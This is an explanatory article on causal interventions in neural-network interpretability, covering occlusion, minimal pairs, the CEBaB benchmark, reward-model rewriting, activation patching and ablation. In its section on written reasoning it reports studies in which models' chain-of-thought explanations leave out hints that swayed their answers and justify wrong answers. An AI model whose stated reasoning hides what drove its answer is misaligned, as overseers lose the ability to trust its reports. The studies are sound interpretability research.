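# Interventions for testing causal claims about neural networks: inputs, internal components and training data

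## What it means to intervene on a neural network

An artificial neural network is a program that uses adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input, such as a text or an image, into an output. A large network has billions of weights, which a training procedure sets from data. Because no programmer writes the rules that the trained network follows, researchers have to find out afterwards why it behaves as it does, largely by experiment. An intervention is an experiment in which the researcher sets some part of the system to a chosen value or rule, leaves the other mechanisms as they were, and measures the result. The part may be the input, a piece of the network's internal computation, the training data, or the process that produced those data.

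In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) consider two possible causes of a language model's refusal to answer a request. The refusal may depend on toxicity in the request, or only on something that often accompanies toxicity, such as the mention of a particular demographic group. A record of past refusals can fit both explanations equally well. But they predict different responses to a friendly question about the group, so a researcher can tell them apart by changing one feature of the request while keeping the other.

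*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) points out that anyone who has a network's weights can trace every output through the arithmetic that produced it. But the trace consists of vectors and matrices, not human concepts like toxicity, so causal claims about such concepts need separate evidence.

### From data to output

The steps that lead to an output run in a fixed order:

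```
data-generating process → corpus → training → weights → activations → output


↑


input
```

Training examples come from some process, such as people writing web pages or a script filling in sentence templates. A developer collects the examples into a training corpus. Training then adjusts the network's weights, usually by gradient descent, which computes how the loss, a measure of error, would change with each weight and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. For language models the loss is often −Σ log p(x), summed over the texts x in the corpus (Dobriban, 2025, *Statistical Methods in Generative AI*). Lowering this loss raises the probability that the model assigns to those texts. After training the weights stay fixed. The input enters only at run time, when the network computes from it a series of intermediate numbers, called activations, and then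 the output.

Researchers have intervened all along this chain. An overview of causal explanation methods by the Stanford AI Lab lists experiments on inputs, internal vectors, statistics of the training data and the data-generating process. Each intervention affects only what comes after it in the chain. Changing the input alters the activations and output but not the weights. Overwriting an activation leaves the input and all earlier computations unchanged. Editing the training data affects the output by changing the weights, so it can alter the network's response to every input.

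The data-generating process can affect a network's output through the run-time input as well as through the training corpus, and the two routes are easy to confuse. Geiger and colleagues draw the causal graph for CEBaB, a benchmark of restaurant reviews. The food, service, noise and ambiance shape what a diner writes, and a network takes the review and outputs a star rating. If the food had been worse, the diner would have written a different review and the rating might have changed, with no change to the network's training.

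Access and cost largely determine which interventions researchers use. Overwriting an activation takes one more run of the network, but it requires access to the internals, and outsiders can often only send inputs to a commercial model. Retraining is far more expensive. Dobriban puts the cost of training a powerful generative model at millions of US dollars or more.

### The parts of a transformer

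Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are short groups of letters ("encoded" might become "en", "code" and "d"), and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write the computation of layer l, at one token position, as

zₗ = zₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

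The vector z is the residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds two terms. The term aₗ comes from the layer's attention block, where several attention heads work in parallel. Each head takes a weighted mix of information from the current and earlier positions. The term mₗ comes from a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, a small network that processes each position separately. In the model of McGrath and colleagues, both blocks take zₗ₋₁ as input, whereas in other transformers the MLP takes the stream after attention has added its term.

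After the last layer the model rescales z and multiplies it by a matrix, which yields one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum. It follows that for two candidate answers A and B

logit(A) − logit(B) = log [p(A) / p(B)]

so the logit difference measures how far the model favours A over B, whatever probability it gives to all other words.

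Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a researcher can remove or replace one term of the sum. Later layers compute from that sum, so the change affects the output both directly and indirectly, by altering what those layers add. The researcher also has to choose the size of the component, which can be a single neuron (one number in an activation vector), a head, an MLP or a whole layer. It can also be a direction (a weighted combination of neurons), since Mueller and colleagues note that features people can interpret often don't line up with single neurons.

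### Readable but unused

Before interventions became common, researchers mostly looked for information inside language models with probing classifiers, or probes. The researcher records activations on many inputs, labels each input with some property, and trains a small classifier to predict the label from the activations. If the classifier succeeds, the property is decodable, meaning that the activations contain information about it. But the classifier is not part of the network, so its success doesn't show that the network uses that information. Belinkov (2021) reviewed the method and its weaknesses in *Probing Classifiers*. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that probes decoded linguistic properties, such as the tense of a verb, about equally well whether or not the network's task required them.

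Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compare probes with interventions. They trained a vision transformer, which treats patches of an image as tokens, to count black shapes on a synthetic grid. Then they applied activation patching, running the model on one image, copying an activation from that run, and writing it over the corresponding activation in a run on another image. In the middle layers, probes recovered the total count from an object's token only weakly. Yet copying the token of an object present in both images from the two-object run into the one-object run changed the answer from 1 to 2. In the final layers, probes read the count from object tokens with over 90% accuracy, but patching those tokens had no effect. A likely reason is that attention has stopped carrying information from the object tokens by then, though Huang and Chang call this reading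 preliminary. In the summary token, which the model uses to make its prediction, the count was decodable by the middle layers, but patching was effective only in the last ones. Huang and Chang tested one small model on 20 image pairs, which is enough to show that decodability and causal effect can differ, but not to estimate how often they do.

Results from a language model are less clear-cut. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a probe that distinguishes true from false statements in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and told the model to answer deceptively. They split the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few active directions out of thousands. They ranked the features by how much weight the probe gave them and, separately, by how sensitive the model's True/False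 score was to them. The top 100 of each list shared only 12 features. Removing features from both lists flipped 13% of the model's answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Removing equally large sets that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random sets flipped 1%.

The 6% still matters, since it is six times the random figure. The gap also narrowed, to 12.2% against 8.5%, on statements not used in the ranking. So the probe gave some indication of where to intervene, but a poor one. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), a study of a recurrent network that solves Sudokus and mazes, probes did even worse. They decoded many task variables, but ablating the directions they had found changed the results about as much as ablating random controls.

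Sometimes a network does use the information that a probe can decode. The standard example is Othello-GPT, a transformer that predicts moves in the board game Othello, which *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) discusses at length. Probes recovered the state of the board from its activations with few errors, which suggested that the model uses this information to predict moves. Experimenters confirmed this by changing the activations to represent a different board. The predicted moves changed in line with what was legal on the new board, even for positions that no legal game can reach.

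### Seeing and setting

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation that distinguishes the two kinds of evidence. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y among cases where X happens to equal x, while P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y when someone sets X to x. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) likens the second to a randomised experiment.

The do-operator requires a structural causal model, which is a set of variables, each with a function that computes it from its direct causes. McGrath and colleagues observe that a neural network already has this form. The input corresponds to the outside conditions, and every activation is a known function of it. The intervention do(Z = z′) replaces the function for Z with a constant. In the causal graph, this removes all arrows into Z and keeps the arrows out of it, so whatever depends on Z now responds to z′.

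Geiger and colleagues call this a hard intervention. A soft intervention replaces the function with another that may still depend on the original causes. In their example, X is a digit from 0 to 9 and Y is true if X exceeds 5. Setting Y to true is a hard intervention, because Y no longer depends on X. Changing the rule so that Y is true if X is at most 5 is a soft intervention, because Y still depends on X. They also define a more general class, interventionals, which construct the new function from the existing one, as in "negate whatever Y would have been". Adding a fixed vector to an activation is an interventional. Applied to a particular network, it is equivalent to a soft intervention.

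The usual measure of an intervention's strength is the average treatment effect. For a cause with two settings it is

E[Y | do(X = 1)] − E[Y | do(X = 0)]

where E stands for the average over the cases of interest. A medical trial has to estimate this by comparing groups, since no patient both takes the drug and goes without it. A network allows the direct comparison. Dobriban writes the effect of changing an input x to x′ (say, replacing "he" with "she") as o(x′) − o(x), where o is some measured output, and averages this over many inputs to get what he calls the total average effect. An average of zero may still conceal large effects in opposite directions, which is a reason to look at the single differences too.

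Confounding makes P(Y | X = x) misleading. A confounder is a variable that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, so they vary together even if neither affects the other. Suppose a model answers questions better about cities that its training corpus mentions often. The mentions may have produced the knowledge, but a city's fame raises the number of mentions and may also make the questions easier, for instance because the answers are easier to guess. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes confounding inside a network, where a layer's activations predict refusal accurately because earlier layers encode another concept that influences both the activations and the refusal. Setting the layer's activations directly removes that concept's influence on them. When nobody can intervene, statisticians try to correct for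 the confounders they have measured, for example by back-door adjustment, but they must then assume that they have missed none.

### Association, intervention, counterfactual

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, and evidence from one level does not by itself answer a question at the next. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) gives everyday examples. The first level is association, P(y | x), such as what a doctor can infer about a disease from a symptom. The second is intervention, P(y | do(x)), such as whether a headache will go away if the patient takes aspirin. The third concerns what would have happened had the person acted differently, given what did happen. It is written P(yₓ | x′, y′), the probability of y under x for a case where the observer has seen x′ and y′.

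Joshi and colleagues use refusal to illustrate the levels. If a model's activations at some layer differ between prompts it refuses and prompts it answers, refusal can be decoded from that layer, but the researcher cannot yet conclude that the layer computes it. If replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses, intervening at this layer affects refusal on the prompts tested. This still does not establish that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism, and the effect may vanish on a new kind of jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's restrictions). At the third level, the researcher takes a single prompt that got a harmful answer and looks for the change in activations that would have made the model refuse it, but finding one supports a conclusion only about that run.

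If a network has fixed weights and no random sampling, researchers can rerun it on the same prompt with one activation changed and see exactly what would have happened. Joshi and colleagues therefore seem too pessimistic about the narrowest counterfactual claims when they consider such claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. Claims about concepts rather than activations ("had the model seen the request as harmful") are harder to verify, because someone has to show that the new activation represents that concept and nothing else.

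### A model with two weights

A network small enough to solve by hand shows how much the choice of intervention matters. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two internal components, h₁ = w₁x₁ and h₂ = w₂x₂. Its output is y = h₁ + h₂. The training data consists of two examples, the input (0,0) with the answer 0 and the input (1,1) with the answer 1.

Training starts with both weights at zero and minimises the squared error. The first example does not affect the updates, since its inputs are zero. The second gives the loss ½(w₁ + w₂ − 1)², whose derivative with respect to either weight is w₁ + w₂ − 1. The two weights therefore receive identical updates, stay equal, and stop changing when their sum reaches 1, at w = (0.5, 0.5).

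Suppose a researcher only observes this model on its training data. The component h₂ equals 0.5 whenever x₁ is 1 and 0 whenever x₁ is 0, so a probe on h₂ would decode x₁ perfectly, although x₁ has no influence on h₂. The process that generated the corpus acts as a confounder because it always made the two inputs equal. It also inflates the apparent effect of x₂. The output is 1 when x₂ is 1 and 0 when x₂ is 0, a difference of 1. If the researcher sets x₂ by hand and leaves x₁ alone, the output changes by only 0.5 on both training inputs. The average treatment effect of x₂ is thus 0.5, and the other half of the association comes from x₁.

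The table gives the output after four interventions. The input (1,0), which never occurred in training, stands beside (1,1) for comparison.

| Intervention | Output at (1,1) | Output at (1,0) | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.5 | |
| Set x₂ to 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | How does the trained model respond if the second feature is absent? |
| Set h₂ to 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | How much does h₂ add to the output? |
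| Set h₂ to its training mean, 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | How much depends on the current value of h₂, as opposed to its typical value? |
| Retrain on all four input pairs with y = x₁ | 1 | 1 | What would the model have learned if the features had varied separately and only the first had determined the answer? |

Setting x₂ to 0 and setting h₂ to 0 give the same numbers here only because x₂ affects the output through h₂ alone, and h₂ is zero when x₂ is. If h₂ had a constant term, so that h₂ = w₂x₂ + b, setting x₂ to 0 would leave b in the sum, but setting h₂ to 0 would remove it. If x₂ also fed into h₁, setting x₂ to 0 would change both components, but setting h₂ to 0 would change only h₂.

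Overwriting h₂ with zero and overwriting it with its average are two types of ablation. At (1,1), the importance of h₂ is 0.5 when measured with zero and 0.25 when measured with the average. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. Using zero removes the whole contribution of h₂, while using the average leaves its typical contribution in place and removes only what h₂ conveys about this particular input. This is why using the average raises the output at (1,0). On the training inputs h₂ is always 0 or 0.5, so it never equals its average.

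The new corpus used for retraining contains (1,0) with the answer 1, which forces w₁ to 1, and (0,1) with the answer 0, which forces w₂ to 0. The output at (1,1) is 1 both before and after retraining, so a researcher who tested only that input would conclude that changing the corpus had no effect, even though both weights have changed and the output at (1,0) has doubled. In the retrained model h₂ is zero on every input, as it is after ablation, but the output at (1,1) is 1 rather than the 0.5 that ablation gave. The outputs differ because ablation leaves w₁ at 0.5, the value it learned when both components contributed to the output, while retraining raises it to 1.

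Even the original corpus did not determine which weights the model would learn, because any two weights that sum to 1 fit both examples perfectly. If training had started at w = (1, 0), the loss would have been zero and the weights would not have changed. Setting x₂ to 0 would then have had no effect on the output, even though this model would have had the same training data as the original model and the same outputs on those data.

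## Changing the input

A researcher intervenes on the input by running the model on two versions of it and comparing the outputs. The second version is hard to make because it should differ from the first in the property under study and in nothing else that affects the model. This gets harder as the property gets more abstract. For example, it is harder to change only the quality of the food in a restaurant review than to change only a patch of pixels in an image.

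### Deleting and masking

The simplest edit is to take something away. In 2014 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus covered parts of images with a grey square to find out which parts a classifier relied on, a method that researchers now call occlusion. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) gives the steps. The researcher moves a patch across the image at fixed intervals, runs the classifier on each partly covered image, and records how far the probability of the original class falls. Adding up these falls at the places the patch covered produces a map of the important regions. For any set p of pixels or words,

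effect of p = f(x) − f(x with p replaced)

where f is the model's score for the class.

*Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) applied the same idea to words and phrases, and also looked for words whose removal improved a decision, to find errors. Its measure, as *Sequential Interpretability* (2020) reproduces it, is the average of (S − S′)/S, where S is −log of the probability of the correct label and S′ is the same quantity after erasure. Dividing by S gives great weight to inputs where the model was confident. If erasing a word lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.5, the score is about −5.6. If it lowers the probability from 0.5 to 0.28, the same proportional drop, the score is about −0.85.

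Removing one word at a time can miss the importance of words that duplicate each other. Suppose a classifier calls a review positive if it contains "great" or "superb", and one review contains both. Deleting either word alone doesn't change the output, so each gets an importance of zero, but deleting both flips it. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) warns that the result depends strongly on how many features the researcher removes at once.

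Shapley values, from cooperative game theory, deal with this by averaging a word's effect over the possible sets of other words. Here "great" adds 1 when "superb" is absent and 0 when it is present, so its Shapley value is 0.5. Occlusion measures the effect only when all the other words are present, so it gives 0. The two measures always agree if the model simply adds up the words' contributions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls occlusion an unbiased estimate of the Shapley value when the features inside the patch are independent of those outside, but that condition can't be sufficient. Even if "great" and "superb" occurred independently, occlusion would still give 0 instead of 0.5.

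The effect also depends on what replaces the missing part. Diallo, Belle and Patras (2024), in *Neural Networks Decoded*, set the chosen features to a baseline value b and leave the others unchanged. They want b to be a neutral reference point, but the formula doesn't ensure that it is, and the experiment always measures the effect of having the original value rather than b. For images, *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) notes that zeros and averages can add information, as black or grey dots, while blurring removes fine detail but leaves coarse shapes visible. *Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs* (2021) adds that such images are far from the classifier's training data, which biases its response.

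*OmniTrace* (2026), which traces a model's answers back to parts of its input, shows how large this problem can be. Hiding a random text passage by giving all its tokens the same average vector lowered the log-probability of the answer by 1.70 nats per token, whatever the passage contained. This made each answer token about 5.5 times less likely on average. Hiding a passage with blank tokens lowered the log-probability by 0.03 nats per token, a factor of 1.03, so almost all of the first effect came from the replacement rather than the loss of the passage. With video and audio, the two replacements gave similar results, so a replacement that works for one kind of input may be useless for another.

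Researchers can remove a word from a text by deleting it or replacing it with a marker for unknown words, but *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (2020) points out that both can leave an ungrammatical sentence. Deletion also changes the position of every later word. To keep the rest of the prompt in place, *COFT* (2026), a method for reducing the influence of sensitive attributes on a model's reasoning, replaces a span of k tokens with k copies of a mask token. It doesn't swap in another identity term because that would introduce a new attribute.

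A more elaborate remedy is to draw the replacement from values that are plausible in context and average over them:

f(x) − E[f(x with p redrawn) | the rest of x]

This is Prediction Difference Analysis, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that it keeps the inputs realistic but requires a model of how the features depend on one another. Redrawing a word measures what it adds to the information in its context, whereas a fixed replacement measures how the model responds to that particular change. For example, the training inputs of the two-weight network in the previous section always had x₁ = x₂. If x₁ is 1, the only plausible replacement for x₂ is also 1, so the measured effect of x₂ is zero, even though setting x₂ to 0 lowers the output by 0.5.

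### Minimal pairs and contrast sets

A minimal pair replaces one meaningful word with another, so the experimenter doesn't have to choose a blank. Dobriban describes a 2023 experiment in which Hadas Kotek and colleagues gave language models the sentence "The doctor called the nurse because he was late", asked who was late, and then repeated the question with "she" in place of "he". The measured effect was the change in the probability of the answer "nurse". Nothing in the sentence makes the nurse more likely to be late when the pronoun is "she", so a rise in that probability is a sign of gender bias.

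Kotek and colleagues also swapped the positions of "doctor" and "nurse", because a model may pick a noun based on whether it comes first or last. A model that follows the stereotype picks the nurse for "she" in both orders, while one that follows position changes its answer when the nouns are swapped. The result shows how a trained model responds to a pronoun, not how swapping pronouns in the training documents would affect it.

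One-word swaps work when a single word carries the property, but for many tasks the smallest change that alters the correct answer is a clause or a rearranged sentence, which someone has to write. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner et al., 2020), experts made small edits to test examples from ten language datasets, usually to change the correct answer. Models scored up to 25% lower on these edited examples, called contrast sets, than on the original tests. They had evidently learned patterns that predicted the right answer in the original data but not after the edits. A contrast set can show that a model responds wrongly to a meaningful change, but identifying the pattern it used instead requires further edits to that pattern alone.

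### Changing a concept

A reviewer may express the idea that the food was good in several sentences or only imply it, so a researcher can't remove it by deleting one word. People who liked the food also often liked the service. Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022) built the *CEBaB* benchmark, introduced in the previous section, to measure the effect of such concepts. They started with 2,299 reviews of 1,084 restaurants on the booking site OpenTable. Crowdworkers then edited each review to change what it said about the food, service, ambiance or noise while keeping everything else the same. The new version could be positive or negative about the chosen aspect, or not mention it. The originals and edited versions total 15,089 texts.

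Five crowdworkers labelled each aspect of every text, and five rated the whole text from one to five stars. For 99% of the edits, at least three of the five saw the intended change. At least three agreed on the star rating for 88% of the texts.

Two versions of a review that differ in one aspect form an edit pair. If x is a review in which concept C has the value c, and x′ is the version in which C has the value c′, the individual effect of the change on a model N is

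N(x′) − N(x)

Here N(x) is the model's list of scores for the five ratings. The causal concept effect is the average over all edit pairs with the same change. Abraham and colleagues trained BERT, an early transformer from Google, to predict star ratings. They trained it on only one text from each group of related edits, so that it couldn't learn the effects directly from the pairs.

Changing a review's description of the food from negative to positive raised BERT's predicted rating by 1.90 stars on average, compared with 1.84 in the human ratings. For noise, the figures were 0.75 and 0.72. Abraham and colleagues describe the model's effects as well aligned with the human ones. For service, however, the change was 1.42 stars in the model and 0.98 in the human ratings, so BERT seems to have given service more weight than people did.

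CEBaB's main purpose was to test explanation methods. Each method had to predict the effect of changing a concept without seeing the edited review, and its error was the average distance between the predicted and measured effects. The table gives the errors for BERT on the five-star task under three definitions of distance. The first covers both direction and size, the second only direction (which ratings gain and which lose), and the third only size.

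| Method | How it predicts the effect | Both | Direction | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Difference between two random outputs | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Sampled review | Output for another review with the desired aspects | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| CONEXP | Difference between average outputs for the two values of the concept | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| S-Learner | Logistic regression from the four aspects to the output | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
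| TCAV | Sensitivity of the output to a direction in the activations | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| ConceptSHAP | Shapley values for concepts | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| CausaLM | A copy of the model retrained to lack the concept | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| INLP | Removal of the concept from the activations | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 |

No method came first on all three measures. S-Learner had the lowest combined error, INLP and the sampled review were about equally good at direction, and the sampled review was clearly best at size. The sampled review is a baseline that involves no analysis of the model, so its results reflect poorly on the more sophisticated methods. It takes a different review that is, say, negative about the food but matches the first on the other aspects, and subtracts the model's output for one from its output for the other. TCAV did no better than chance at direction, and ConceptSHAP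 did worse than chance.

The comparison somewhat favored the sampled-review method and S-Learner, which received the direction of the change and predicted labels for all four aspects. TCAV, ConceptSHAP, CausaLM and INLP received neither. CausaLM and INLP can also estimate only the effect of removing a concept, not of reversing it. Still, researchers were using these methods to explain models, and CEBaB showed that the explanations often failed to predict what the model would do.

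Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, improved on these scores by training a copy of the model to reproduce the original's outputs on edited reviews. The best combined error for BERT fell from 0.74 to 0.45 when the copy learned from 19,684 pairs with human edits. It fell only to 0.63 when the copy learned from nearly four times as many pairs (74,574) of separate, roughly matched reviews.

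### Why a rewritten text is only approximate

An ideal counterfactual review is the one the same diner would have written if only one aspect, such as the food, had been different. Nobody can observe that review, so CEBaB relies on a crowdworker's guess. One worker, asked to make a review negative about noise, changed "a HOTEL restaurant" to "an extremely loud restaurant". The majority rating fell from three stars to one. But the edit also removed the remark about the hotel, so the noise may not explain the whole drop. Edits that hide an aspect often just delete a sentence, which makes the text shorter.

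Abraham and colleagues could check part of this variation because the dataset contained 176 pairs of edits of the same review with the same goal. In most pairs, the two ratings differed by at most one star. This suggests that random differences between editors had little effect on the ratings, but it doesn't rule out an effect from changes that all editors tend to make, such as shortening the text, since these would affect both versions.

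Language models can make such edits quickly, but they also make changes that nobody requested. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) examines this problem in reward models, which score a language model's responses and stand in for human preferences during training. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a positive tone raises a response's score. Comparing the average scores of positive and negative responses is misleading if the negative ones also contain more typing errors. Asking a language model to rewrite each response in the opposite tone can still leave a difference in typing errors between the two versions. GPT-4o, which the study used for rewriting, corrected these errors even when told to change only the tone.

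Their remedy is to rewrite twice. The researcher turns a positive response into a negative one, turns that back into a positive one, and compares the two rewrites, leaving the original out. To see why this helps, write the reward as A(W) + B(ξ). W is 1 if the response has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't, and ξ stands for everything that the rewriter may change by accident. Comparing an original that has the attribute with its rewrite gives

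A(1) − A(0) + B(ξ) − B(ξ′)

The last two terms don't cancel, because ξ contains the original writer's errors and ξ′ the rewriter's polish. Comparing the second rewrite with the first gives

A(1) − A(0) + B(ξ″) − B(ξ′)

Now both accidental parts come from the rewriter, and if they follow the same distribution, their difference averages to zero.

Reber and colleagues tested this with an attribute that should have no effect: whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typing errors only to the reviews that did. One of these reviews had a reward of −7.6, while its rewrite and the rewrite of that rewrite both had −5.6. Comparing the original with its rewrite would suggest that the initial vowel lowers the reward by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites gives the correct answer of 0. Over the whole dataset, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero as they added more errors,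 but the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

The proof needs two assumptions. The rewriter's accidental changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the reward must simply add to the attribute's effect. The first assumption fails if, for example, the rewriter uses more elaborate language whenever it makes a text positive. A second rewrite cannot remove this difference, because only one of the two texts has the more elaborate language.

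A more helpful answer is often longer because the additional information makes it helpful. Whether to hold length fixed therefore depends on what "helpful" should mean, which better rewriting can't resolve. Any instruction to the rewriter implies one meaning or another. Reber and colleagues accept that such ambiguity is unavoidable and advise stating the instruction as clearly as possible. The direction of the change also matters, since making helpful responses unhelpful can have a different average effect from making unhelpful ones helpful.

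For real reward models, comparing averages gave much larger effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than the double rewrite did, and smaller effects of sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known preference of reward models for long answers may be mainly an artefact of comparing averages. Their evidence covers a few models from 2024, so it is a better reason to doubt earlier measurements than to conclude that reward models in general don't favour long answers.

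Language models can also write the counterfactuals for CEBaB. Wu and colleagues gave GPT-3 examples of edited reviews, asked it to edit a new one, and measured how the classifier's output changed. For RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, the combined error was 0.48, compared with 0.78 for the best earlier explanation method. The error depended heavily on the quality of the examples. For an LSTM, an older type of network, it was 0.49 when the examples were human edits but 0.76 when they were pairs of separate reviews, slightly worse than the best earlier method.

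Matton and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, used counterfactuals written by a language model to test other models' explanations of their answers. They changed one concept at a time in a question, measured the effect on the answer, and compared it with the influence that the model's explanation implied. On questions about social stereotypes, some explanations left out the influence of a person's social identity and attributed the answer to the person's behaviour.

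### Editing written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. They generate text one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. A researcher can therefore stop a model partway, change the reasoning written so far, and let it continue. Whether the written reasoning affects the answer is a different question from whether it mentions everything that affected the answer, though the two are easy to confuse.

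In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model's answer depends on the reasoning it writes first. They cut the reasoning short and asked for an immediate answer, or inserted a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there. The answers often changed on algebra problems but rarely on easy science questions, which the model seems to have been able to answer without the reasoning.

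In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues changed the prompt to test whether models' explanations mention what influenced their answers. In one test, they put several solved examples before a question and reordered the options in those examples so that the correct one was always (A). In another, the prompt suggested a wrong answer. The largest drop in accuracy on a set of 13 tasks was 36%, for GPT-3.5 with a suggested answer. The explanations that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 wrote almost never mentioned these influences and instead gave reasons for the wrong answer.

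Both studies predate reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested two of these models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. In the cases where the model switched to the hinted option, they checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged it in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

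Some switches would have happened without the hint, because the models' answers vary from run to run. Chen and colleagues corrected for this using the rate at which the models switched to options that the hint didn't favour. After that correction, the comparison of prompts shows that the hint had an effect, and that the reasoning usually leaves out some of what influenced the answer. The reasoning may still have influenced the answer too, because a hint can steer a model towards an option that the model then reaches through arguments it writes down and relies on.

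Inserting an error has the same problem as putting a grey patch on a photograph, because the model may never write such a sentence on its own. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) therefore let the model write the replacement. They stopped a reasoning model just before a given sentence in its solution to a mathematics problem, had it continue 100 times, and kept the continuations whose first sentence differed in meaning from the original. They compared the final answers of these continuations with those the model gave when the original sentence stayed in place. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt about earlier steps had larger effects than sentences that carried out calculations.

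As with redrawn words, this measures what a sentence adds to the text before it. A calculation may be essential to the solution and still score low, because the earlier steps already make the model almost certain to do it.

*Thought Branches*, a follow-up by Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), compared sentences inserted by hand with sentences the model generated itself. In decision-making tasks, the inserted sentences had small and unstable effects by comparison. Macar and colleagues also found that a model often restates a deleted idea later, so a single deletion can make an important step look unimportant. When they kept resampling until the idea no longer returned, removing key planning statements had large effects.

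They also examined hints that the reasoning never mentioned. Such a hint shifted the reasoning slightly at many points, and the influence persisted when they removed the hint from the prompt but kept the reasoning written so far. At least in those cases, some of the hint's effect passed through the written text.

### Same outputs, different mechanisms

Experiments on written reasoning can locate part of a cause in the text because researchers can read and edit it. But most of a model's computation happens in its activations, and changing the input does not show which activations produced an effect. For example, the two-weight network from the previous section computed h₁ = 0.5x₁ and h₂ = 0.5x₂ and added them. A second network could compute h₁ = 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, keep h₂ at zero, and also add them. The two networks give the same output for every input, so no deletion, minimal pair or rewrite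 can tell them apart. Setting h₂ to zero on the input (1,1) can, because the first network's output falls from 1 to 0.5 while the second's stays at 1.

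## Switching off a component

In an ablation, the researcher overwrites a component's activation with a value that contains no information about the current input, for example by setting h₂ to zero. Neuroscientists use the same logic in lesion studies, where they infer what a brain region does from what an animal can no longer do after the region is damaged.

Engineers pruned networks, removing parameters or components to make them smaller, long before anyone used removal to explain them. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) trace pruning to a 1989 paper by Yann LeCun and colleagues. McGrath and colleagues recount that in 2016 Andreas Veit and colleagues deleted layers from trained image classifiers and found that layers often did not depend on one another. In 2019, Paul Michel and colleagues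 reported that they could remove individual attention heads from a transformer without much loss of performance. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) point out that such a result could mean either that the heads did little or that other components made up for their loss.

### Four replacement values

Let A(x) be a component's activation on input x, and let M(x, a) be the model's output on x when the researcher sets that activation to a. The common types of ablation differ only in the choice of a. In the table, X and X′ are independent random inputs from the task under study, and L measures how far the ablated model's output is from the original output M(X).

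| Type | Replacement for A(x) | What it removes | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | The component's whole contribution | Nothing |
| Mean | E[A(X′)] | Everything that varies with the input | The typical contribution |
| Resample | A(X′) | Information about this input | A realistic activation, with information about another input |
| Optimal | a\* = the constant a that minimises E[L(M(X, a), M(X))] | Information about this input | The constant that changes the output least |

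García-Carrasco and colleagues note that zero ablation of a transformer component is equivalent to deleting it, and mean ablation is equivalent to replacing its output with a fixed vector.

A component's importance is usually measured by averaging L over many inputs. In the two-weight network, h₂ has a mean of 0.25 and a variance of 0.0625 on the training inputs. With squared error, mean ablation gives an average L equal to the variance, 0.0625. Zero ablation gives the variance plus the square of the mean, 0.125. Resample ablation gives twice the variance, also 0.125, because the replacement varies as much as the original. The best constant in this network is the mean, so optimal ablation also gives 0.0625.

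Mean ablation can distort the result. Suppose a component outputs +1 on half of the inputs and −1 on the other half, and the next layer squares that output. The square is always 1, so the model doesn't use the sign. Zero and mean ablation both set the output to 0, a value it never normally takes, and the square drops to 0. Resample and optimal ablation leave the square at 1.

### How far importance depends on the choice

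Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can damage the output. It deletes information that later layers need, and it may also insert false information, which they call spoofing. Only the damage from deletion reflects what the component contributed. A resampled activation can make the model treat the input as a different one, or it can contradict what the other components convey about the input, a combination that never occurred in training.

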